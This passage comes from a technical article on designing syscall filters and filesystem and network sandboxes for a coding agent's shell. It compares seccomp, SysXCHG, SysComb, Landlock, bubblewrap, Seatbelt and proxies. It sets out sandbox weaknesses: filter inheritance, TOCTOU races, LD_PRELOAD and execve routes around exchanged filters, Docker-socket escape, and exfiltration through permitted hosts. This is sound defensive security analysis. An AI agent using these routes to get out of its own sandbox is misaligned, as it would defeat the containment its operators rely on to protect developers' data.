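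| Under 0.5% | 8 | `ptrace`, `perf_event_open`, `bpf` |

Filters can therefore block rarely used calls for almost every program, but commonly used calls for fewer than half. Development work benefits less, because debuggers need `ptrace` and performance profilers often need `perf_event_open`.

### A modest list with powerful calls

git has a modest profile too. Canella and colleagues built a tool called Chestnut, which found 82 calls when it analysed git's source code and 85 when it analysed the compiled program. In test runs, git used only 42. (The two analyses used different C libraries, so the small difference between them means little.)

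But git's list of system calls includes `execve`, and a process that can use `execve` can try to run any program it can reach. Of 175 known kernel vulnerabilities, the filter derived from git's source code would fully block 34%, and the filter derived from the compiled program would fully block 58%. For `true`, a tiny program that only reports success, the figures are 98% and 83%.

It is harder to say whether anyone can know the list in advance. sysfilter could identify the program to be started in only about 30% of calls to `execve`, and the library to be loaded in about 37% of calls to `dlopen`, a function that programs use to load plug-ins while running. Programs often take these names from a settings file, a command line or a user's input. DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter isn't meant for programs that run arbitrary scripts or other programs, such as command-line interpreters,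 which include shells.

### Writing the list by hand

The simplest way to write a profile is to read the program and list the system calls it needs. Alhindi and Hallett watched seven developers with seccomp experience do this. Each had an hour to confine a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log once it reaches a certain size.

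Six developers produced a working filter, all using an allowlist. Every list permitted the same nine essential calls, but the lists ranged from 9 calls to 27. Two developers forgot `exit_group`, which the program needs only when something goes wrong. Another added several variants of the same calls in case a different C library or processor used them. Only one developer restricted any system-call arguments.

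Two developers copied everything `strace` had listed, including the calls that a program makes only while loading. Their filters permitted 15 unnecessary calls, including one for starting other programs. One of the two had ChatGPT turn the list into a filter, and the confined program failed after a few rounds because the list didn't include `rename`. The first trace had ended before the log was big enough to be renamed.

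C library functions made the developers' job harder by hiding the system calls they make. Two developers saw `lseek` in the trace and only later worked out that it came from opening the log in append mode. Another found after finishing that the kernel had used `restart_syscall`, which appears nowhere in the program's logic, and couldn't reproduce it.

Seven people are too few to generalise from, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge. But the program was a very easy case, because it was short, used no unusual libraries and didn't change during the hour. An agent's shell runs far larger programs, many of which the developer has never read.

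### Working it out from the code

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover branches that no test reaches. Later tests found gaps in sysfilter's profiles, which DeMarinis and colleagues had described as complete.

Canella and colleagues ran sysfilter on three statically linked programs, which contain all their library code in one file. Its default mode found 18 system calls in FFmpeg and 12 in the Redis server. A cruder mode, which treats every function as reachable, found 53 and 74. The default mode had wrongly discarded `main`, the function where a C program's own code begins, and most of the program with it. The test may have been unfair, because sysfilter's designers intended it for a different kind of program file. Canella and colleagues argue, however, that their files should have been easier to analyse.

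*B-Side* (2024) also found gaps by comparing static analysis with traces of the test suites for six servers and databases. Both sysfilter and Chestnut missed system calls that the programs made, while the paper's own tool, B-Side, missed none.

Static tools also include calls that a program never makes. On 557 Debian programs, *B-Side* reports averages of 43 calls for its own tool, 95 for sysfilter and 271 for Chestnut. Each tool failed on some of the programs, so the averages cover different sets. But even Chestnut's counts for one program differ widely. Canella and colleagues got 106 calls for Nginx from its analysis of the compiled file, while the *B-Side* comparison got more than 268. The figure of 85 for git is therefore an estimate that depends on the tool and how it was set up.

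One cause of extra calls is the indirect call, in which a program picks a function while it is running. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) address this at run time in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*. When the program makes a suspicious call, their system checks the chain of functions that led to it and refuses the call if the chain doesn't match a path that the earlier analysis found. This works only for code analysed in advance.

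Plug-ins are a problem for every static tool. B-Side needs the user to name the modules that a program might load. Fewer than 10% of the 557 programs used `dlopen`, but Python uses it to load packages with compiled parts, and the agent may have just installed such a package. Canella and colleagues note that static tools often can't analyse programs that generate machine code as they run, as many JavaScript engines do.

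Interpreted programs are even harder to analyse. A static tool that analyses the Python executable examines the interpreter, not the script, so the resulting list of system calls has to cover every call that any script could request through Python's built-in functions. That list can be far too broad for the script being run and still omit a call that a compiled extension module makes.

### Recording it from runs

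Tracing has the opposite weakness. It records only the calls made during the traced run, including those from scripts and plug-ins, so it misses calls the program makes only in other runs.

*How to use the new Docker Seccomp profiles* (jessfraz, January 2016) describes an attempt to build a filter for Chrome. jessfraz used the browser under `strace` for a day and turned the log into an allowlist. Chrome wouldn't start because the list lacked six calls, including `unshare` and `setns`, which Chrome uses to build its sandbox. Finding them took hours of guessing, and jessfraz concluded that hardly anyone else would go to the trouble.

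Test suites cover more of a program than a day of ordinary use, but not all of it. The tests that Canella and colleagues ran covered 77% of the lines in Redis and 59% in FFmpeg. *BEACON* (2025) records a container in several environments, in case it behaves differently in each. It starts recording only after the container's set-up has reached a `prctl` or `seccomp` call, which helps keep set-up calls out of the profile, a safeguard that the two developers who copied everything from `strace` lacked.

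Chestnut combines static analysis with tracing, and git needs both. `git diff` and `git log` failed under the filter from static analysis because the programs they started made system calls that git itself didn't. Both commands worked after Canella and colleagues traced them and added the missing calls. But if the user later chooses a different pager, the old trace may not include all the calls it makes.

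How long to keep recording is partly a guess. Mehedi and colleagues watched 64 high-risk packages for one to ten minutes and saw no new behaviour after two minutes, so they used that limit for the full collection. They note that malicious code can stay dormant indefinitely.

Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) say in *SysComb* that most applications install one overly permissive filter at start-up and rarely change it. They say this is because developers don't know which calls their programs make, restructuring a program for several filters takes work, and fast releases come first. Their system records the calls a program makes in each stage of its work and later switches filters as the program moves between stages. It doesn't require changes to the program, but a developer still has to mark where each stage begins.

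The gain from such stages may be small. When *B-Side* used static analysis to divide Nginx into stages, each main stage still needed about 80 of the program's 93 system calls. Someone also has to know the program well enough to mark the stages, which is unlikely for a tool that an agent has just installed.

### Code that the agent has just written

If the agent writes a small C program to reproduce a bug, nobody can have traced it before, but a static tool could analyse it after it is compiled and before it runs. sysfilter took about 30 seconds on the median Debian program, and Chestnut's compiler version lengthened git's build from about 66 seconds to 84. Such delays are reasonable for a program the agent will run many times, but less so for one it rewrites every minute. If the agent writes the program in Python, there is no new compiled file to analyse, only the same interpreter as before.

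Just before new compiled code runs, a tool can often produce a usable estimate of the system calls it will make. This is harder for scripts, plug-ins and programs whose names the agent chooses as it works.

Even an accurate profile might not help against hostile code, because it lists all the calls that a program makes, including any the developer wouldn't want. DeMarinis and colleagues assume that the program is benign and that an attacker takes it over later through a bug. A filter made beforehand then blocks any call that the attacker needs and the program doesn't. Canella and colleagues make the same assumption, and intend their tracing only for a controlled, benign environment. A malicious install script is hostile from the start, so a filter built from its code or from a recording of its calls will permit the calls that the attack uses.

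## Why a shell's filter must cover every program it may start

Even with an accurate profile for every tool on the machine and no hostile tools, a coding agent couldn't limit each tool to the system calls it needs. Seccomp attaches a filter to a process, and the filter stays in place when one program starts another.

### How a filter passes to child processes

A shell starts a command by calling `clone` to make a copy of itself, which then calls `execve` to replace the shell's code with the command's. According to *seccomp(2)*, the copy inherits its parent's filters, and they stay in force after `execve`. Gaidis and colleagues explain that this is because the kernel keeps the list of filters in its record of each task, and `clone` copies that list while `execve` leaves it unchanged. The process also keeps its ID number and open descriptors when `execve` changes its program and memory.

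This rule closes an obvious escape route. If a child process could drop its parent's filter, a hijacked program would only have to start a child to be free of it. But the rule also has a cost. Let N(p) be the set of calls that program p needs, and P(p) the set that the kernel permits it. Only three events matter:

```
installing a filter that allows F:   P becomes P ∩ F
clone:                               P(child) = P(parent)
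execve:                              P stays the same
```

None of these can add a call to P. For every descendant d that p starts after installing its filter, P(d) is therefore a subset of P(p). But d works only if N(d) is a subset of P(d). It follows that P(p) must contain N(d) for every such descendant, as well as p's own needs:

```
P(p) ⊇ N(p) ∪ N(d1) ∪ N(d2) ∪ ... ∪ N(dn)
```

The shell must have permission for calls that it never makes itself, and an attacker who hijacks the shell can use them all.

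### Three programs, one of them a minute old

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a project's file watcher. It writes a small C program, `repro`, that triggers the bug, adds it to the test suite, and runs `make test`. For simplicity, we treat `make test` as a shell, `sh`, that starts a test runner, `run-tests`, which compiles `repro` and starts it. The sets below are much smaller than real ones and leave out the compiler.

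| Program | Calls it needs | Calls it must have under inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| `sh` | `read`, `write`, `clone`, `execve`, `wait4` | 8 |
| `run-tests` | the same five and `openat` | 8 |
| `repro` | `read`, `write`, `openat`, `inotify_init1`, `inotify_add_watch` | 5 |

The shell itself needs only five system calls, but its filter must allow eight so that the programs it starts can run. Two of the eight are inotify calls that only `repro` makes. `repro` did not exist when the agent installed the filter, so nobody could have known to allow them. If the filter blocks them, `repro` fails, and neither the shell nor the test runner can restore them.

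Only `repro` can run with just the calls it needs, because it starts no other program. To do so, it has to install its own filter, which few programs do. The test runner could install one just before starting `repro`, but that filter would have to permit `execve`, since `repro` can't start without it. `repro` would then be allowed a sixth call that it never uses.

Container software has the same problem. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how runc, the program that launches containers for Docker, installs a filter, gives up its privileges and then calls `execve` to start the container's own program. runc has to install the filter first because doing so may require one of those privileges. The filter must therefore permit every system call runc still has to make, and the container keeps those permissions for as long as it runs.

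A shell's filter needs to allow only the system calls used by programs that may run under it. An agent's own process is usually outside the sandbox, so it could start a new shell for each command and choose a new filter each time. If the agent compiled `repro` in one command and ran it in the next, it could analyse the program in between. But `make test` compiles and runs the program in a single command, so the agent can't analyse it before it runs.

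### Exchanging filters when a program starts

SysXCHG, the system that Gaidis and colleagues built, changes the inheritance rule itself. Each program file carries its own filter, and the kernel swaps filters at `execve`:

1. Before anyone runs the program, an analysis tool works out its profile. The prototype uses sysfilter, but other tools would do.
2. A second tool writes the filter into a new section of the program file.
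3. Someone signs the file with a private key. The signature covers the filter as well as the code.
4. When a running program calls `execve`, the kernel first checks that the current filters permit the call. Then the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that checks files against signatures, verifies the new file.
5. If the signature is valid, the kernel discards the old program's embedded filter and installs the new program's.

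In the example, `sh` would be allowed five system calls, `run-tests` six and `repro` five. If a process installs a filter in the ordinary way, the kernel still passes it on to descendants and never replaces it with another.

Gaidis and colleagues used PaSH, a suite of shell-script benchmarks, to measure how many more system calls a program must be allowed because its descendants inherit its filter. For each program that started others, they compared the calls it needed itself with the calls that it and its descendants needed together. The table shows a selection of these programs. `xargs` runs a command on items that it reads from its input, and `collect2` is a helper that the GNU compiler uses for linking.

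| Benchmark | Program | Different programs beneath it | Needs | Must have | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather analysis | `xargs` | 1 | 51 | 109 | 113.73% |
| Package compilation | `bash` | 69 | 84 | 176 | 109.52% |
| Audio processing | `bash` | 3 | 84 | 173 | 105.95% |
| Package compilation | `make` | 3 | 74 | 123 | 66.22% |
| Package compilation | `collect2` | 1 | 46 | 58 | 26.09% |
| Sorting a file | `bash` | 2 | 84 | 102 | 21.43% |
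| Finding the shortest scripts | `xargs` | 1 | 51 | 52 | 1.96% |

One descendant can double the set of system calls a program is permitted, as happens with `xargs` in the weather analysis. In another benchmark, `xargs` needs only one extra call. Nearly all the listed programs also gained at least one call that Gaidis and colleagues class as security-critical because it appears in real exploits.

Package compilation is the closest of these benchmarks to an agent's work. The top-level shell started 69 different programs, directly or through others, and its filter had to allow 176 calls to cover them all. That is more than twice what the shell itself needed, but less than half of the 361 calls in the tested kernel. The audio benchmark needed almost as many calls for only three programs, so the number of calls doesn't grow in proportion to the number of programs. Programs share most of their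 calls, and a few programs that need many calls account for much of the rest.

This weakens the simplest explanation for the agents' wide filters. Because programs inherit the shell's filter, its list must be wider than a typical program's, but a list that covered a known build could still block half the kernel's calls. The count of 176 comes from static analysis, which can both add and miss calls, and from programs that the researchers could identify by running the benchmark. To use a list this narrow, an agent would need to know which programs its next command will start.

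Exchanging filters takes little time. The prototype includes xfilter, an optional replacement for seccomp's usual filtering. When ordinary seccomp installs a filter, the kernel simulates it for each call number so that the kernel can later skip the filter for calls that are always allowed. With xfilter, a tool works out the allowed numbers beforehand, and the kernel gives the process its own copy of the system-call table, with error functions in place of the blocked calls. This cut installation time by 76% to 97%, although xfilter can't check arguments.

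| Workload | Slowdown with seccomp filters | Slowdown with xfilter |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short shell scripts | 1.42% to 7.81% | about 0% to 3.30% |
| Larger benchmarks | about 0% to 2.74% | about 0% to 1.71% |
| Package compilation alone | 2.74% | 1.71% |

These figures include signature checking. The short scripts slow down most because they start many programs that run for only milliseconds. Among the larger benchmarks, package compilation slowed down most, by 2.74%, which a developer would hardly notice. The prototype needs a modified kernel, with about 600 added lines of code.

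### Exchanged filters under a coding agent

SysXCHG assumes that the programs contain benign code and that someone has approved them in advance. A coding agent's shell breaks both assumptions.

A program that the agent has just built, such as `repro`, has no signature, so a kernel that checked every program file would refuse to run it. The prototype checks only files in one designated group, because Gaidis and colleagues expect people to protect selected chains of programs. A new file outside that group would run without a check. The kernel lets a program with no embedded filter make every system call, so an attacker who could write and start such a file would gain access to the whole kernel interface.

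A service outside the sandbox could analyse and sign each new binary, which would add a delay. But a signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the service signed it. If the program was hostile from the start, its signed filter would permit the calls its attack uses. To prevent this, the service would need a list of calls it never grants. That list would have to suit any program the agent might reasonably build, which makes it a general-purpose filter of the kind SysXCHG was supposed to replace.

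Interpreters are harder to filter. When the agent runs a Python script, `execve` starts the Python interpreter and the kernel installs the interpreter's filter, so the script gets the same calls as every other Python script on the machine. If the script imports a malicious package, there is no new `execve` and the filter doesn't change. A script can also use Python's standard `ctypes` module to call any function in the C library, including one that makes a system call by number. A complete profile for the interpreter would therefore permit every system call, and whoever writes a narrower one has to judge what scripts should do.

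A confined program might also gain system calls by starting a program with a wider filter. Gaidis and colleagues discuss how an attacker could abuse this change of filter by running a new program that has no filter or by altering the filter in an existing one. Signatures can stop both attacks, but they don't stop an attacker from starting an unaltered program that has more permissions and accepts instructions. A hijacked `xargs` is allowed only 51 system calls, but one of them is `execve`, so it could start Python with a script the attacker chose, or a debugger whose signed filter has to permit `ptrace`.

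The attacker may not need a program that runs scripts. The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load a chosen library into a program. The prototype's policy checks the files that programs execute, not the libraries they load, so the attacker's library could run inside a signed program and make any system call that program's filter allows.

If a program can call `execve`, a determined attacker who controls it can use the system calls allowed to that program and to every program it can start and control. This is nearly the same set that an inherited filter would have to allow. Switching filters when a new program starts still makes an attack harder by adding a step, and it fully confines programs that start no others.

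Ordinary filters stay in force when a process executes a new program, so an agent could combine them with the signed filters. One wide filter on the shell would limit all its descendants, and the signed filters would further restrict familiar tools such as git and the compiler. This would help if an attacker used a malformed file to hijack one of those tools. An install script that was hostile from the start could probably still make any system call that the wide filter permits.

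### Filters that change with a program's phase

Inheritance also causes problems within a single program. A web server makes some calls only while starting up and others only while answering requests. Because an ordinary filter can't be loosened, the filter for the first phase must also allow every call that any later phase needs, just as a shell's filter must allow every call that any of its descendants needs.

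Jia and colleagues modified seccomp to accept filters written for eBPF, the newer and more capable form of BPF. An ordinary seccomp filter can't store data between calls, but an eBPF filter can store a variable for the current phase. The program makes a dummy system call when it moves from start-up to serving, and the filter then switches to the list of calls allowed while serving. Stored state would also let a filter permit `execve` once and refuse it afterwards, which is what runc needs.

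A test on six servers compared the two kinds of filter. Nginx, a web server, used 52 calls during start-up and 93 while serving, 109 in total. An ordinary filter has to permit all 109 at the start, while the eBPF filter permitted only the 52 needed for start-up, a cut of 52.3%. Across the six servers, the cut ranged from 33.6% to 55.4%. During serving, when strangers can send the server malicious requests, both kinds of filter permit the same calls.

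Rossi and colleagues report that the Linux developers never merged this change. Their own system, SysComb, uses eBPF features already in Linux 6.6 and later, so it needs no modified kernel, although loading it requires administrator rights. SysComb records the calls made in each phase that the developer has marked, along with the order of the phases. It later blocks any change of phase that isn't in the recording.

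SysComb has two strategies for switching between the phases' lists of allowed calls. The "seccomp-like" strategy never lets a process gain calls, so each phase's list must also include the calls that later phases need. The "least-privilege" strategy allows each phase only its own calls, and the list can grow again when the phase changes. Rossi and colleagues tested both strategies on nine servers and databases and compared them with a single filter for the whole program.

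| Phase | Average cut, seccomp-like | Average cut, least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | none | 35.22% |
| Waiting for connections | 11.82% | 47.97% |
| Serving a request | 20.77% | 22.05% |
| Cleaning up | 76.34% | 76.34% |

In the serving phase, letting the list grow again gains little over the stricter strategy, but both improve on a single filter. For 17 of 45 kernel vulnerabilities, filters for the serving phase protected more of the nine applications than a single filter did. Each call takes somewhat longer, however. `getpid`, one of the quickest system calls, took 166 nanoseconds with no filter, 217 with seccomp and 487 with SysComb set to refuse calls. In the server benchmarks, the difference between SysComb and seccomp was small.

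An agent's shell repeatedly waits for a command, starts it and waits for it to finish. It therefore never reaches a serving phase, and it needs `clone` and `execve` until it exits. Under the seccomp-like strategy, the shell's list would have to include the calls of every phase that can follow, which again means those of every program it may start. Some development tools also start each other in a loop, as when `make` starts a shell that runs `make` in another directory. SysComb merges the lists of any phases that form a loop, so those phases would all have the same allowed calls.

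The least-privilege strategy avoids that merging, but it relies on the recorded order of phases to stop a hijacked program from moving to a wider list. A shell can legitimately start almost any program next, so the order rules out very little. `repro` would have no marked points and no recording. SysComb also does not directly support interpreted languages. Rossi and colleagues suggest marking functions inside the interpreter instead, which requires knowing how those functions relate to what the script is doing.

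| Mechanism | When the list can change | When it can grow | What someone must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seccomp | When a process adds a filter | Never | One list for the program and all its descendants |
| SysXCHG | At `execve` | When a new program starts | A profile and a signature for each program file |
| Seccomp with eBPF | At any call | When the filter's rules say so | A filter with a list for each phase |
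| SysComb | At marked points in the code | At those points, under least-privilege | Marked points and a recorded run |

All four need someone to know the programs beforehand, or else to choose a list broad enough for programs that nobody has seen.

### Android's list for apps it has never seen

Android has to run apps that its developers have never seen, and it confines them with an allowlist. The list starts from `SYSCALLS.TXT`, the file from which Android generates the system-call functions in its C library, bionic. The build process then removes the calls on one list and adds those on others, according to *SECCOMP BLOCKLIST APP*, an Android file copied into the source code of Fuchsia, another Google operating system. Android applies the resulting allowlist to processes it starts from the zygote, the parent process of every app.

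| Step | Calls on 64-bit Arm |
|---|---|
| Calls in the C library's file | 219 |
| Removed for apps | −24 |
| Added for all zygote processes | +31 |
| Added for apps only | +1 |
| Total permitted | 227 |

The files may come from slightly different versions, so the total could be off by a few. The removed calls include those for mounting filesystems, loading kernel modules, setting the clock and rebooting. Android also blocks `io_uring`, as Chromium does. But Android apps can call `execve`, `ptrace` and `unshare`, which a renderer's filter blocks.

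The reasons given for the additions, most of them in Android's *SECCOMP ALLOWLIST COMMON*, show how a list grows when its authors don't control the programs it covers. `perf_event_open` is there for performance tools, and `tkill` for `strace`. The file also permits a group of "(potentially) useful new syscalls" that the C library doesn't use yet, some as recent as Linux 6.13. According to a comment beside one of them, adding support later is tricky when so many filters already exist. In Android's *SECCOMP ALLOWLIST APP*, most entries cite a bug number, and nearly all apply only to 32-bit apps or older processor types. The one that applies to 64-bit Arm is `renameat`, which some old apps still use although the C library no longer does.

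Inheritance has also lengthened the list of permitted calls. Android must install the filter while the new process still has administrator rights, before the process switches to the app's own user account. The filter therefore has to permit `setresuid`, the call that makes the switch, and the app keeps that permission.

Android can keep its list to 227 system calls partly because most apps reach the kernel through one C library. Android's developers maintain that library, so they know which calls it can make even without knowing the apps. A coding agent's tools don't share one library. They may use glibc or musl, and Go programs usually make system calls without any C library.

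### Docker's list for whatever is in the container

Docker has less control than Android over the software it runs, because a container can hold almost any Linux software with its own C library. Its default profile is also an allowlist. According to Docker, the profile returns an error for calls it refuses and permits a few calls only with certain arguments. Docker recommends leaving the profile unchanged.

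Docker says the profile disables around 44 system calls. If it disabled exactly 44 on Linux 6.0.8, 317 of the 361 calls would remain. The number varies because some rules depend on the kernel version, the processor architecture and the container's privileges, according to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev.

| Setting | Programs | Calls permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium renderer | One, known in advance | 106 |
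| PaSH package compilation | `bash` and 69 others, identified by running it | 176 |
| Android app | Unknown, but mostly using one C library | About 227 |
| Docker container | Unknown | About 317 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Android's is for 64-bit Arm, which lacks old calls such as `open` and `fork` that x86-64 still has. Its 227 calls are therefore a larger share of those available than they would be on x86-64. The order still makes sense, because people permit more calls when they know less about the programs a list must cover.

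A shell's filter must allow a wide range of system calls because the programs it will run aren't known in advance, but it can still be an allowlist. Docker's default allowlist is nearly as permissive as a denylist, but it blocks any call that Linux adds later. Much of the software that an agent runs already works in Docker containers under the default profile, so a similarly broad allowlist should suit most of an agent's commands. It would still break some, such as tests that start a browser with its own sandbox.

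## What a system-call filter cannot distinguish

A list of allowed system calls that suited every command would still let an agent's shell read the developer's private keys. The shell needs `openat` to read source code, and a filter can't distinguish between files.

### One call for a source file and a private key

Suppose a test runner reads `src/parser.py` and a malicious install script reads `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. The package manager then connects to PyPI, and the script connects to a stranger's server. On x86-64, the filter receives something like this, with invented memory addresses:

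| Action | Call number | First argument | Second argument | Third argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source file | 257 (`openat`) | −100 | `0x7ffc8b2e1c40` | 0 |
| Read the private key | 257 (`openat`) | −100 | `0x7ffc8b2e1c40` | 0 |
| Connect to PyPI | 42 (`connect`) | 3 | `0x7ffc8b2e2e80` | 16 |
| Connect to the stranger | 42 (`connect`) | 3 | `0x7ffc8b2e2e80` | 16 |

For `openat`, a directory argument of −100 means "start from the current directory" and a flags argument of 0 means "read only". The path itself is text in the program's memory, and the filter receives only its address. Two programs can keep different paths at the same address, so a rule about the address would not control which file is opened.

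A system-call filter can't check the remote IP address or port in a `connect` call, because both are in a structure in memory. The filter receives only the socket's descriptor, a pointer to the structure and the structure's length.

A filter can still check arguments that are plain integers. It can refuse every `openat` call that requests write access, or every `socket` call that requests an internet socket. But a coding agent has to edit files and download packages, so either rule would stop its work.

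### Chromium's answer to `clone3`

Chromium's developers met the same problem when Linux added a new way to create threads and processes. The older call, `clone`, takes its flags in a register. The newer one, `clone3`, takes the address of a structure that contains the flags, and the structure's size. With glibc, typical requests look like this to a filter:

| Request | Through `clone` | Through `clone3` |
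|---|---|---|
| Create a thread | flags `0x3d0f00` | an address, 88 |
| Create a process | flags `0x1200011` | an address, 88 |

A renderer needs to create threads but must not create processes. When it calls `clone`, the filter can check the flags and allow only threads. According to a comment in Chromium's baseline policy, `clone3` takes "a pointer argument which we cannot examine", so the filter would have to allow both or refuse both. It returns ENOSYS because glibc then falls back to `clone`, whereas glibc would treat EPERM as a final refusal.

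This works only because an older call does the same job with arguments the filter can read. Files have no such call, since `open` takes a pointer just as `openat` does. Chromium therefore refuses the whole group of calls that name files and lets the broker decide which files to open. A compiler or a test runner can't work that way without changes to its code.

### Checking an argument from outside the kernel

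Instead of deciding for itself, a filter can pause a call and notify a supervisor. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes how the supervisor can then read the paused program's memory through a file under `/proc` and find the path. But the program may have a second thread that is still running:

1. Thread A calls `openat` with the address of the text `src/parser.py`.
2. The kernel pauses thread A and notifies the supervisor.
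3. The supervisor reads the text, sees a permitted path and tells the kernel to continue.
4. Thread B overwrites the text with `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`.
5. The kernel reads the text for itself and opens the private key.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Because of it, the manual says the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about a call. A supervisor may let a call continue only if something else would block the call after such a change.

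The race is older than seccomp. Janus, which researchers at Berkeley built in the 1990s, and Systrace, which Niels Provos developed a few years later, used a process outside the kernel to judge system-call arguments. In 2003, Tal Garfinkel catalogued the hazards of such designs, including arguments changed after the check and indirect paths, which reach the same resource by another route, such as through another process. File names allow a further race, because an attacker could replace `src/parser.py` with a symbolic link to the private key after the supervisor has approved the name.

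A supervisor can avoid the argument race by making the call itself. It copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file and adds a descriptor for it to the program's table. Linux has let supervisors add descriptors this way since version 5.9. The original call never runs, so the kernel never reads the program's copy of the path again. The supervisor is then a broker like Chromium's, except that the confined program doesn't have to send it messages.

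By the time the supervisor reads the memory, the paused thread may have ended, and the kernel may have given its ID to an unrelated process. A signal may also have interrupted the call, and the program may then have reused the memory. The kernel gives each notification a unique number, and the supervisor must confirm that this number is still valid after reading the memory and before using what it read.

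### Landlock's rules for directories and ports

The kernel can avoid the race more simply by checking the file after it has found it. Landlock does this. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's own documentation, explains how a process uses it to confine itself:

1. The process creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as reading and writing files. Landlock will refuse every listed action that no rule allows, and ignore actions that aren't on the list.
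2. It opens a directory, for example `/usr`, and adds a rule that allows reading and executing everything beneath it. The rule refers to the directory through a descriptor, so it doesn't depend on the text of a path.
3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges, as it would before installing a seccomp filter.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself. Its future children inherit the restrictions, and no process can remove them.

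When a confined program later calls `openat`, the kernel copies the path into its own memory and follows it to a file. Landlock then looks for a rule on that file or on one of the directories above it. If thread B changes the program's copy of the path at this point, the change has no effect, because the kernel no longer reads that copy. A symbolic link doesn't get around the check either, since Landlock checks the file at the end of the link.

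A process can add more rulesets, up to a limit of 16, and an action is allowed only if every ruleset permits it. An agent could therefore let a shell write to the whole workspace and give a test runner a narrower ruleset.

Landlock's developers number the versions of its interface, and most versions have added something that a process can restrict.

| Restriction | Version |
|---|---|
| Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files | 1 |
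| Moving files between directories | 2 |
| Truncating files | 3 |
| TCP ports | 4 |
| `ioctl` requests to devices | 5 |
| Signals, and sockets with no place in the filesystem, outside the sandbox | 6 |
| Unix sockets that have a path, outside the sandbox | 9 |
| UDP ports | 10 |
| Administrator powers and namespaces | 12 |

Version 9 matters to developers because `ssh-agent` and the Docker daemon listen on sockets with paths. In earlier versions, a process could connect to such a socket even if no Landlock rule covered its directory.

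Few machines can use version 12 yet. Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) includes a flag from version 11 but not the rules for administrator powers and namespaces, so version 12 probably needs a kernel later than 7.3. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026).

Landlock's filesystem rules can't yet restrict `stat` or `chmod`, among other calls. A confined script that can't read the private key may still be able to learn its size, or change its permissions so that other users of the machine can read it.

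For an agent, the more serious limit is that network rules can specify ports but not hosts. PyPI and a stranger's server can both accept connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so a rule that allows one also allows the other.

### Bubblewrap's view of the filesystem

Bubblewrap gives a program its own directory tree and leaves out the files that it shouldn't reach. A simplified command might look like this:

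```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --bind ~/project ~/project --unshare-net sh
```

The steps are:

1. Bubblewrap moves into new namespaces, which give it a private set of mounted filesystems.
2. It mounts an empty filesystem, held in memory, as the root of the new tree.
3. It makes `/usr` appear in the tree as read-only and the project directory as writable. These are the same files as before, not copies.
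4. It switches to the new tree and detaches the old one.
5. It starts the shell.

If an install script tries to open `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the kernel looks up the path in the new directory tree and returns a "no such file" error. It doesn't need to check a rule, because no path in the tree leads to the key.

However, a script can use everything in the sandbox's file tree, including sockets. If a developer mounts the Docker daemon's socket there so that tests can use containers, a script can use it to start a container with access to the whole disk. The daemon runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits on which files are visible don't apply to it.

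When developers combine these two mechanisms, bubblewrap has to build the tree before Landlock takes effect, because a process under Landlock's filesystem rules can't mount anything.

### Seatbelt's named operations

On macOS, Seatbelt names the operation as well as the object. A profile for the same shell might contain these rules:

```
(deny default)
(allow process-exec process-fork)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr"))
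(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8080"))
```

A system library turns the profile into a compact form and passes it to the kernel before the shell starts. When a process in the sandbox tries to open a file, the kernel finds the file, then looks for a rule that matches both the operation, such as `file-read-data`, and the file's location. The same profile applies to child processes.

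Several system calls can lead to one operation. A profile that refuses `file-write*` for a directory covers the calls that could create, change or delete something there, so its author doesn't have to list them. Other operations don't involve files, such as `sysctl-read`, which covers the request for cache sizes that crashed the Mojo compiler.

Seatbelt's network rules have a limit similar to Landlock's. A rule can specify a port, but the host must be either `localhost` or `*`, which means any host.

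### A proxy that checks host names

Landlock and Seatbelt can't name a host on the internet, and bubblewrap can only share the machine's network or remove it. Sandboxes therefore often add a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside. For a package download, it works like this:

1. The sandbox blocks direct connections and leaves one route open, to the proxy.
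2. An environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` gives programs the proxy's address.
3. The package manager asks the proxy to connect it to `pypi.org` on port 443.
4. The proxy compares the name with its list. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the IP address, opens the connection and passes the encrypted data in both directions. Otherwise it returns an error.

The proxy receives the name over a socket, then checks and uses its own copy, which the confined program can't change afterwards.

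But a script can still leak data through a permitted host. If `github.com` is permitted, the script can upload the developer's source code to an attacker's repository there. The proxy can check the host's name, but encryption hides which repository the script is using.

### Precise about files, loose about kernel code

Filesystem and network rules precisely control which files and hosts a process can reach, but they do little to limit which kernel functions it can run. When Landlock blocks an attempt to open the private key, the kernel has already started the call and followed the path. The process can also make hundreds of calls that the rules don't cover, and an attacker can look for a flaw in any of them. Seccomp, by contrast, stops a call before the kernel function runs, but it treats every file that `openat` could open the same way.

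Seatbelt and Landlock offer exceptions. Seatbelt has an operation for connecting to device drivers, and denying it prevents a process from reaching the drivers' code. Landlock version 12 can let a process create a user namespace while limiting the administrator powers it gets there. This would only partly help with tests that start a browser, because creating any other kind of namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a single permission that covers a very wide range of administrative actions.

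A renderer needs few rules about files and hosts because it can reach both only through other processes. A coding agent's shell opens thousands of files directly and connects to hosts directly or through a proxy. Most of the protection for the developer's data therefore has to come from rules about files and hosts, however few system calls the shell is allowed to make.

### Sandlock's division of the work

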